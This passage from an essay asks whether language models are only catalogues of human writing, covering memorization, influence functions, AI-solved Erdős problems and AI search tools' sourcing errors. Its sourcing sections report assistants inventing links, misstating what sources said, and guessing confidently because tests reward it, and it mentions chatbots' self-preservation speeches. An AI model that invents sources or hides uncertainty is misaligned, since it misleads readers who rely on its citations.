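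Piper's claim is probably too strong. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so her comparison mixes the effect of post-training with years of growth in model size and data. Aaronson thought that each GPT model up to GPT-4 seemed smarter than the one before even without reinforcement learning, and that the biggest differences between them were computing power and training data. Hussain and colleagues, who also stress post-training, note that pretraining still takes the vast majority of the computing power and data. One of Piper's readers objected that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions and that nearly all the information is already in the base model. The information about Hayes presumably was, and instruction training got the model to produce it on request, in approximate metre. Developers have since put more of their effort into post-training, so her claim may be closer to the truth now.

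Another of Piper's tests is weaker evidence than she thinks. When she asks a chatbot for grammatical but very surprising text, it produces some. She takes this as a sign that the model can use prediction, even in reverse, and is more than a predictor. But by Shalizi's account of sampling, surprising words are likely to follow a request for them. Her general point that a description of pretraining isn't a description of the product is stronger, and Shalizi partly concedes it in his footnote.

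### An argument for safety removed

If all these replies succeed, the argument that LLMs can't plan because developers train them to predict text is no longer a reason for calm. That doesn't make it likely that LLMs plan, let alone that they plan anything harmful. Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case for LLM cognition. Piper writes that there are reasons to think AI will never develop a will that could turn against humanity, and reasons to start calling one's congressman. Aaronson's list of possible futures includes one in which AI surpasses the greatest human minds and never becomes a threat, perhaps because people who fear it are only projecting their own habits onto it.

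The objection also weakens some arguments for alarm. If the training objective doesn't determine what the finished system does, then nobody can reason directly from "developers reward it for high scores" to "it will pursue high scores at any cost". Alexander mentions the monk who takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution optimized for reproduction. The monk is a nuisance to anyone who hopes to predict behaviour from an objective, whether they expect obedience or catastrophe. (Arguments for catastrophe need several further steps in any case.)

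### Who has to prove what

Those who compare LLMs to catalogues have a better answer than Shalizi's flat denial. They can say that how something was made is evidence, though not proof, of what it will do. People have used this argument to make predictions, some of which came true. A machine that learns which words go together should pick the ruler over the teapot, and in 2023 several models often did. Grzankowski and colleagues are right that the slogan "it's just predicting" explains any output after the event and so forecasts nothing, but their objection doesn't apply to this more careful argument. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi extend their point about rare cases to anything novel, where they expect models to do badly, possibly without any sign of it. Someone who says that an LLM has acquired an ability its construction makes unlikely should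 therefore have to show it.

Animal behaviour researchers have worked in roughly this way for over a century. Morgan's Canon tells them not to credit an animal with a higher ability when a simpler one would explain what it did. Millière and Buckner suggest the same rule for LLMs. Their simple explanation is Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance. They start by assuming that an LLM is a Blockhead, and they think the evidence refutes this. By contrast, if something converses coherently and seems to have interests, Grzankowski and colleagues would treat it as having a mind until there is reason not to.

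The choice of starting point matters less as good evidence comes in. Bayes' rule says by how much, if one compares a model that plans with one that only imitates planning:

$$\frac{P(\text{plans}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{imitates}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{plans})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{imitates})}\times\frac{P(\text{plans})}{P(\text{imitates})}$$

Suppose a sceptic who knows only how developers build LLMs gives a model a 5% chance of being able to plan, or odds of 1 to 19. She sets it a problem that a planner would solve 90% of the time and an imitator 3%. If the model succeeds, the odds rise thirtyfold, raising her estimate to about 61%. A second success, on an unrelated problem with the same success rates, raises it to about 98%. But if the training text contained a very similar problem, an imitator might solve it 60% of the time, and one success would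 raise her estimate only from 5% to about 7%.

What a test shows about a model depends heavily on how new the problems are, and companies rarely publish their training data. Grzankowski and colleagues add that there is no settled view of how different a problem must be to count as new. Failures can also be misleading. LLMs have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but this may be because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than because they reason badly. Other failures look more like a stored answer. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. People make a similar mistake when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind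 Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

People who demand proof should say beforehand what would count. Aaronson accuses sceptics of treating chess as the height of human insight until Deep Blue won, and then moving on to Go. In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that Aaronson was rewriting history. Davis said people were impressed at the time and disagreed only about what the victories implied. Aaronson conceded that his description doesn't fit every sceptic.

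The burden of proof also depends on the claim. A psychologist is right to assume the simplest explanation, because little is lost by being slow to credit a model with planning. But a company that gives an agent the gardener's card details is claiming that the agent is safe to use. The fact that nobody has shown it can plan is weak support for that claim, so the company should have to produce evidence too.

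Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence that bear on what LLMs can do. The architecture, learning objective, size and training data can be known without running the trained model, and the catalogue argument draws mostly on these. The other two are the model's behaviour and the computations inside it. Farrell and Shalizi concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the representations inside these networks are often obscure, and that some may not correspond to any human concept. That makes it hard to be sure whether a network contains a plan.

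Researchers still need to test whether a model can reach a correct result that nobody had written down, and new mathematics is an obvious test. They also need to test whether it can keep pursuing a goal over many steps, with real tools, when something goes wrong halfway. It would also help to know how much of any such ability comes from pretraining and how much from rewards for completing tasks.

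## Whether models only return what people have already written

A card catalogue can't send a reader to a book that nobody has written. If LLMs shared that limit, the worst they could do is spread existing knowledge faster. Some evidence suggests that they share it, because LLMs store a good deal of their training text word for word.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract whole books from four publicly available commercial LLMs, partly by repeatedly prompting them to continue the text. In most cases, the researchers recovered nearly exact text from at least part of the first chapter, but the output often drifted from the book after that. They tried only fourteen books, and they call their result for any one book a "loose lower bound" on what the model has memorized.

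Researchers can look more closely at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a team tested books one short window of text at a time and recovered large amounts of text from some books by Lewis Carroll, James Joyce, J. K. Rowling and J. R. R. Tolkien. Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times more of certain books than the team's worst-case estimate. Surprised by this, the team tried to rebuild a heavily memorized book by giving the model a single passage of the original and letting it continue from its own output, and they succeeded.

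For a famous novel, the model offers more than a library catalogue, because it has the text as well as the catalogue entry. But people quote and copy famous novels all over the web, so they probably appeared many times in the model's training data, while a nursery's page about salt-tolerant plants may have appeared only once.

### How much text fits inside a model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the total. The difficulty is telling storage from skill, as with the three-digit sums. They got round this by training models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn. Anything a model then predicted better than chance, it must have stored. As they increased the amount of random data, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (A letter in an ordinary text file takes eight bits, or one byte.)

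For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives

$$70\times10^{9}\times 3.6\ \text{bits}=252\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 31.5\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Suppose the model's developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes of text, about 1,900 times as much as the model could hold. At half a megabyte per novel, the model has room for about 63,000 novels, while its training text would fill 120 million. English compresses well because it is repetitive, but even if the text shrank to an eighth of its size, less than half of one percent of it would fit.

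The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from much smaller models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to 70 billion is a long extrapolation. It also varies between model families. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar random-data test on another family, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate the 70-billion-parameter model would hold 7 gigabytes. Capacity grew with the number of parameters in both studies, which makes the extrapolation a little safer. Even if 3.6 were a tenfold underestimate, the model would have room for only about half of one percent of the uncompressed text, so it still couldn't be a complete library.

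The calculation gives the total space, which might be divided unevenly among texts. A model could hold all of *Alice in Wonderland* and nothing of a particular forum thread.

Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorized it until they reached their storage capacity. As the researchers added more data beyond that point, the models stored less of any particular text and began to generalize, which means using patterns learned from other text to predict text they had not seen.

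Shalizi accepts all this. In his March 2026 talk he says that generative AI "doesn't just repeat its training corpus", that it can't memorize everything, and that it produces things it could never have memorized. He calls it information retrieval "and synthesis". So the more careful defenders of the comparison claim that outputs come from what people wrote, by way of learned formulas, not that every output is a stored passage.

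### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers can test this with an influence function, which estimates how much one training document raised or lowered the probability of a particular output. The direct method would be to retrain the model without the document and compare the results, but that is easy only for something tiny, such as the sea holly example, with its 70 cases of "sand" and 30 of "clay". Adding one more document that says "clay" raises the best-fitting probability of "clay" from 30/100 to 31/101, or about 0.7 percentage points. Adding one that says "sand" instead lowers it by about 0.3 points.

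Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so the influence function uses calculus to predict the result. For a document z, a prompt c and an output y, it is

$$I(z,y)\approx \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid c)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

The last term is the direction in which one more copy of the document would push the parameters. H measures how strongly the rest of the training text resists a push in each direction, and dividing by it gives how far the parameters would move. The first term is the direction that makes the output more probable. If the two directions agree, the influence is positive. In the sea holly example, the formula gives the same 0.7 points for "clay" and 0.3 for "sand".

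H has one row and one column for each of a model's parameters, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real model. Shalizi remarks that undergraduates can grasp the mathematics and that the real work was making it run at scale. He credits this to Grosse and colleagues, whose *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) approximated H for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

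One of Shalizi's slides identifies an influential passage from the study as Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*, the sequel to the novel in which HAL, a ship's computer, kills members of the crew. That fits his view that chatbots get their speeches about self-preservation from science fiction. Other findings fit it less well. In small models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the output. In large ones, they were more likely to share its subject, sometimes in another language. The study also found an odd weakness in which a passage lost nearly all its influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

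In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues found that the training documents that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer but showed how to solve that type of problem, in a worked solution or code. The same document tended to influence the answers to many problems of that type.

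The factual answers were much like those a reader would find in a library. The mathematical answers also drew on human writing, since somebody wrote the worked solutions. But a library reader has to apply the method to her own numbers, and here the software did that. Gopnik could reply that applying a known method is the kind of small step she always allowed.

These findings depend on approximations. The researchers could score only part of the training text, and the formula assumes that training has reached an optimal set of parameters, which isn't true of large models. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the problems had known answers. Testing whether software can go further requires questions that nobody has answered.

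### Open problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had worked well as a card catalogue, locating published solutions, but it had not solved the problems itself.

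OpenAI had a better case seven months later, in May 2026, when it published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture generated by an unreleased model. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and Bloom called those results "big news". But the announcements didn't include the number of failures or the full cost, and nobody outside the company could tell how much mathematicians had helped.

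Bloom then worked on a controlled test with Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them as the most interesting and apparently difficult of the 652 unsolved problems on his site, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, without human guidance and with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

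A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small trusted program checks every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to judge whether an argument sounds convincing. The checker also compared the submitted statement with a trusted copy, in case a model had proved an easier statement that looked similar.

The models had no internet access, but they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Adding this library had made no difference to scores on an earlier set of conjectures, perhaps because the models had already trained on so much text that they had little to gain from it.

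A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Outside the official test, Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more.

| Problem | What Erdős's question was about | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
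| 74 | Whether a network can be almost two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | How tightly one can pack numbers whose sums all differ | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Whether a network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
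| 571 | Which growth rates occur when one forbids a pattern in a network | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, and their largest is only 7. Doubling always works, and for n numbers it makes the largest one half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found ways to reduce that to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős, who began thinking about the problem in 1931, conjectured that the largest number can't go below some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, with enough numbers, it can go below any such fraction. The proof doesn't establish how many numbers that takes.

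Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also seem to contain three, although Adamczewski and Bloom describe their comparison of the arguments as superficial. If Astra had copied from one overlooked source, it would presumably have produced the same argument each time.

Models have also failed often. Epoch AI made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other problems without solving any, and the five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing in all. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". Some of the failures may come from the format, since a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget translating it into Lean. OpenAI's unit-distance disproof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because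 it had to rebuild a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

By 29 October, the count had reached 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's list of solutions, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, mostly from a model it had not released. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The article also cites *Scientific American*'s report that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links to Lean versions of many of the proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. By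 their count, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. If all the full solutions are correct, there are about 230 of them, or 6% of the problems posed.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries about the majority that have no Lean proof, as Infobae's *OpenAI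 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November.

A Lean proof settles less than it seems to. It guarantees that the steps lead to the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the release as a whole. Outside checking of the best-known claims had got this far by early November:

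| OpenAI's claim | Lean proof | What people outside the company have done |
|---|---|---|
| A region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros (6 October) | Yes | Repeated the Lean check; the formal statement is nine lines long |
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids (8 September) | Yes | Found that the Lean proof and the accompanying paper don't match |
| A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be (26 October) | Yes | Begun to examine it; the group says that taking part is not certification |
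| A proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use, is mathematically sound (26 October) | Not public | A committee of five physicists has the 1,147 pages, and OpenAI has withheld them from everyone else |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the study, led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, that found the mismatch in the second row. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. For the third row, SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* names the examiners. Two of them helped propose the hypothesis, so they have no obvious reason to judge its disproof leniently.

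The Navier–Stokes result also raises the question of copying. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). If they are right, part of the result was already in their files, and it is poor evidence of what the software can find by itself. The Erdős test is much less open to this objection, because no published solution to any of its 68 problems was known in August, and as of late October Epoch AI had evaluated no model with a published knowledge cutoff later than June.

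The zeta result matters most for the argument about novelty. The zeros of the zeta function govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region along each edge. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript rules out zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. This means the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. The number theorist Calegari called the manuscript's result "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis.

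OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure to produce this result, so it probably took far more computing than the rest. The company has published prompts for only ten of the 372 results, so it is hard to judge how much steering the others had.

### Recombination

None of this proves that the models had new ideas, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge. They write that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, even when the arrangement is new, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve a famous problem. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and slightly modified textbook methods were enough to solve them. Even the zeta manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together, and Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality as "nothing much".

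Nobody can say with much confidence how many new ideas the proofs contain until more people have restated them in more natural terms, which will take a while. One mathematician told a colleague that the paper on a favourite problem of his was so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Bloom found Astra's solution to problem 1 natural only after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

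But an LLM could lack deep originality and still give people something nobody had found out before, which the catalogue comparison was supposed to rule out. Yiu and colleagues allowed for recombination, but expected little beyond steps like the one from a short ladder to a taller one. If recombination means steps of that size, the mathematical results are strong evidence that LLMs can do more than recombine. If the word also covers a result about a region without zeta zeros, it covers most of what mathematicians publish, and calling a system "only" a recombiner no longer tells anyone what it can't do. Astra has settled a question that Erdős couldn't, so the 2023 experiment in which models chose the ruler over the teapot, failing at something children manage, is also a poor guide here.

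Shalizi ends his talk by denying that generative AI is "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". He gave the talk in March, before the unit-distance disproof, and "problem-solving" now needs a special meaning to apply only to people. His stronger point is that people, from singers of oral epics to scientists, often work by formula too. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished the talk, goes further and suggests that much of what people call original thought is the same shuffling of patterns.

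Defenders of AI often try to raise its standing by pointing out how much people achieve with inherited formulas. The same point also weakens their case, because a system that mechanizes those formulas could then achieve a lot without having anything like a mind. Shalizi can therefore keep his account of what an LLM is, but not the inference that an LLM must be limited to what people have already written.

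Models may still lack the ability to come up with good mathematical questions. FrontierMath Erdős tests whether they can solve problems that other people posed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Litt, who says that finding the right statement is often much harder than proving it. There are hints that this gap is closing too. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model did. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

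The reply that seems hardest to dismiss is that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof. Developers can reward a model in training for proofs that pass, and when the model is used, software can try one approach after another and keep whatever the checker accepts. Success under those conditions might be weak evidence about subjects where nobody can check the answers, and Farrell and Shalizi could still be right to expect models to do badly with novelty there. The failures fit this explanation to some extent. Errors turned up within a day in a release where most results lack a Lean proof, and mathematicians expect to find more.

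The October results don't all look like lucky finds from a long search, though. A model can stumble on a counterexample by trying many candidates, but by Leech and colleagues' count only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Most of the rest are proofs of general statements, which require a long argument with every step in place. An automatic check can show that an argument has failed, but the model still has to come up with the next one. Some checks also take a lot of work, such as the one that needed 1.2 million lines for an 18-page proof.

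If there is a limit on how far models can go beyond what people have already written, it doesn't keep them from learning worrying skills such as breaking into computers. Software can learn to write programs or break into computers through repeated attempts, because it finds out within seconds whether each one worked. Learning which drugs work is slower, since a new drug may need years of trials.

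## Whether users can still reach and check the sources

A computer can check a Lean proof, but it can't check advice about road salt on heavy clay in the same way, so a gardener has to find out who gave the advice and how they knew. A library helps her do that. It also keeps the books that its cards describe, so two readers who follow the same card ten years apart open the same book. A chatbot's paragraph may have no provenance, meaning no record of who wrote it and where it came from, because perhaps no single document contains it. If so, comparing chatbots to libraries makes their answers seem easier to trace than they are.

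### What a list of documents gives a searcher

Shah and Bender, an information scientist and a linguist at the University of Washington, made this criticism in *Situating Search* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. They were responding to Google researchers who wanted search engines to answer questions directly, as an expert would, instead of listing documents.

Their opinion of LLMs is even lower than Shalizi's. They hold that a model trained only on text learns the form of language and none of its meaning, so when it gets a sum right, "no reasoning is involved". The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend, but their main argument doesn't depend on it, because that argument is about what searchers lose even when the answer is correct.

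Looking up a fact, such as the height of Mount Fuji, is only one reason to search. Shah and Bender use a scheme from the 1990s by the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, which classifies searches by four choices. A person may be looking for a known item or just scanning, and may want to pick something or learn about a subject. She may be able to specify what she wants or only recognise it when she sees it, and she may want the information itself or a description of what sources exist. These choices combine into 16 strategies, and people switch between them in the middle of a task. Shah and Bender accept that a chatbot's single composed answer can help someone who knows exactly what she wants, but they think chatbots serve most of the other strategies badly.

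One of their examples is a tenant who asks who can help her avoid eviction. The web has pages on this from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list of search results shows her this range, and she can start to work out which is which. A chatbot might blend several of these sources into one paragraph with a link or two, and she would never learn how varied they were.

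Another example is someone in the United States who wants the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse. Many hospitals and insurers run such a line for their own patients, and their web pages say that "you" can call at any time. Search results would at least show the organisation's name or web address beside each number, whereas a chatbot may repeat the invitation without saying whose patients it is for. A librarian would ask which insurer the caller has. Shah and Bender thought a chatbot would need advances on the level of science fiction to stand in for a librarian here, which now looks too pessimistic, since chatbots do sometimes ask such questions. But when a chatbot doesn't ask, the caller can't tell that it should have.

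They also worry that an answer in fluent prose seems final, and that people who stop comparing sources get worse at it.

### How a reference can lead nowhere

A cataloguer makes a card with the book in front of her, so every card in a well-kept catalogue refers to a real book. She may mistype the date, and someone may later steal the book, but nobody would make a card for a book that never existed unless they invented it.

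An LLM without a search tool samples a reference word by word, like the rest of its output, without looking anything up. Suppose there are three real papers on salt-tolerant plants, each with its own author, title and journal. Mixing the parts gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible references, and only three are real. A model that has learned which authors, titles and journals are typical of the subject, but not which belong together, would produce a real reference one time in nine. The other eight would look just as credible because they would also have a real botanist's name and a real journal.

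The problem mostly disappears for a famous paper, because the training text repeats its details so often that the model probably stores them together, as it does with famous novels. So the model's references are most reliable for the works a reader could most easily have found without it.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the user gets an answer with links to pages that somebody wrote. *Web search in Latin America*, a November 2026 paper on how search engines and language models choose news, explains that the model may first turn the user's question into several searches. The product may then reorder the results by its own criteria, such as favouring trusted sites.

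A model that writes a web address itself may invent it, just as it can invent a journal article. The address may also be real but lead to a page that says something different from the answer. Researchers have two measures for this second problem, and Stanford HAI, a university institute, described an early test that used them on four AI search products. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that the cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they come with. If an answer has ten statements and twelve links, and the links fully support eight of the statements, recall is 80%. If nine of the links support the sentence beside them, precision is 75%. Recall shows how much of the answer a user could verify, and precision shows how often following a link will be worth her time.

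### What journalists found when they checked

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large check of this kind with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. They graded 2,709 answers on whether each was accurate, gave enough context, separated opinion from fact, avoided adding a slant, and made claims that its sources supported.

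| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant sourcing problems falls from 31% to about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often wrote phrases like "according to Radio France" but linked to a different source or to none.

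The other three failed less dramatically. ChatGPT answered a question about China's exports with detailed figures, many of which did not appear on either page it cited. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The other six included pieces on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave Norway's NRK links to pages that had never existed. NRK pointed out that readers who followed such a link on a divisive subject might think NRK had quietly deleted an article.

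Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and wrongly concluded that the broadcaster had said he hadn't. When a card catalogue has nothing on a subject, the user finds no card, rather than a false statement about what a source said.

The assistants refused only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, which includes extra ones that individual broadcasters added. The EBU and BBC report quotes OpenAI researchers, who blame training and tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing among the made-up plant references above earns a ninth of a mark on average, so guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. The report also quotes NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' rate of not answering fell from 31% to zero in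 the year to August 2025, as they took up web search and, with it, links to sources.

I would not read 45% as today's error rate.

The models tested are more than a year old, and in the BBC's two rounds of testing the share of answers with significant problems had already dropped from 51% to 37%. The journalists were judging how assistants treated their employers' work, and had asked for those employers' sources "where possible". Nobody graded the pages a search engine would have returned for the same questions. The EBU was still citing the same figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

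*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, describes a narrower test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Library catalogues exist for this kind of retrieval, and an ordinary search engine can attempt it by matching the excerpt's words. The AI tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong, according to eWeek, and Fortune (2025) noted that the tools' answers rarely expressed uncertainty.

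*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports May 2026 results from Forum AI, a startup that put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also said that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to have errors buried in them. If that is right, readers who treat good links as a sign of a good answer will do worse than those who ignore the links. But the startup graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The error count also doesn't show whether the cited pages supported the claims, and there is less evidence on that for 2026 models than for 2025 models.

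### Whether people follow the links

A link helps readers check a source only if they open it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app record their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary above the results.

| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
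|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | No summary to click |
| Stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |

Pew observed people's searches rather than running an experiment, and the searches that produced a summary differed from those that didn't. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced one, against 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its site and will click, while someone who types a full question may be satisfied with a sentence. Some of the gap in click rates, 8% with a summary and 15% without, therefore probably comes from the type of search, and Pew's figures can't separate that from the effect of the summary.

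Even on the older kind of results page, without a summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits (right-hand column). Many presumably read the line or two under each link and left. They had at least seen the names of several sites, but they hadn't checked any of them.

Surveys point in a similar direction. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of people said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. But those are shares of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, and only about 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news in a given week, so the 4% could be a sizeable minority of the people who had any chatbot links to click.

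Fewer clicks also affect the people who write the pages. According to the EBU and BBC report, the *Financial Times* had lost 25% to 30% of the readers who used to arrive through search. In the BBC's audience research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. A library catalogue, by contrast, sends readers to authors, and readers don't blame an author for an error on a catalogue card.

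### The older systems had faults too

Defenders of chatbots can fairly object that critics compare them with an ideal library, when most people were using a search engine. *Re-orienting search engine research in information science* (2023) describes search engines' quality threshold for including a document as very low, and their rankings can also mislead. Shah and Bender cite the scholar Safiya Noble, who documented how searches for "Black girls" returned pages of pornography. They also recall that in 2021 Google answered a question about India's ugliest language with Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. That answer came from a snippet of text Google had taken from a web page, so search users were already getting single, confident answers before chatbots.

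Library catalogues have biases too. In the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many public libraries use to arrange their shelves, the numbers from 220 to 289 cover the Bible and Christianity, while other religions have traditionally shared the 290s. The scheme is public, so anyone can see this bias, and librarians have argued about it for decades. Similarly, Shah and Bender argue that a person looking at a biased list of search results can still ask where the pages come from and what is missing, but a single answer in a neutral voice gives her much less information to judge by.

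Google's AI summaries don't seem to link to very different sources from its ordinary search results. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the links in the summaries Pew examined and 17% of those in ordinary results. For news, however, *Web search in Latin America* found that language models used less local and less diverse reporting than search engines.

Developers can also build a chatbot that is much closer to a library. ChatEurope (2026), a project of European media organisations, runs one that never searches the open web. It draws on articles that editors have collected and links to its sources in every answer. People sent it almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team says its hardest technical problem was getting the model to rely on the articles rather than its general knowledge, and that it gave up the fastest model because the answers left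 out details. It also says that vague questions tend to bring up articles from the wrong period, and that many users wanted personal advice, which news articles can't provide. This is the team's own account and gives no error rate, but in this design editors select the sources, as librarians do, and users can follow a link to a named work.

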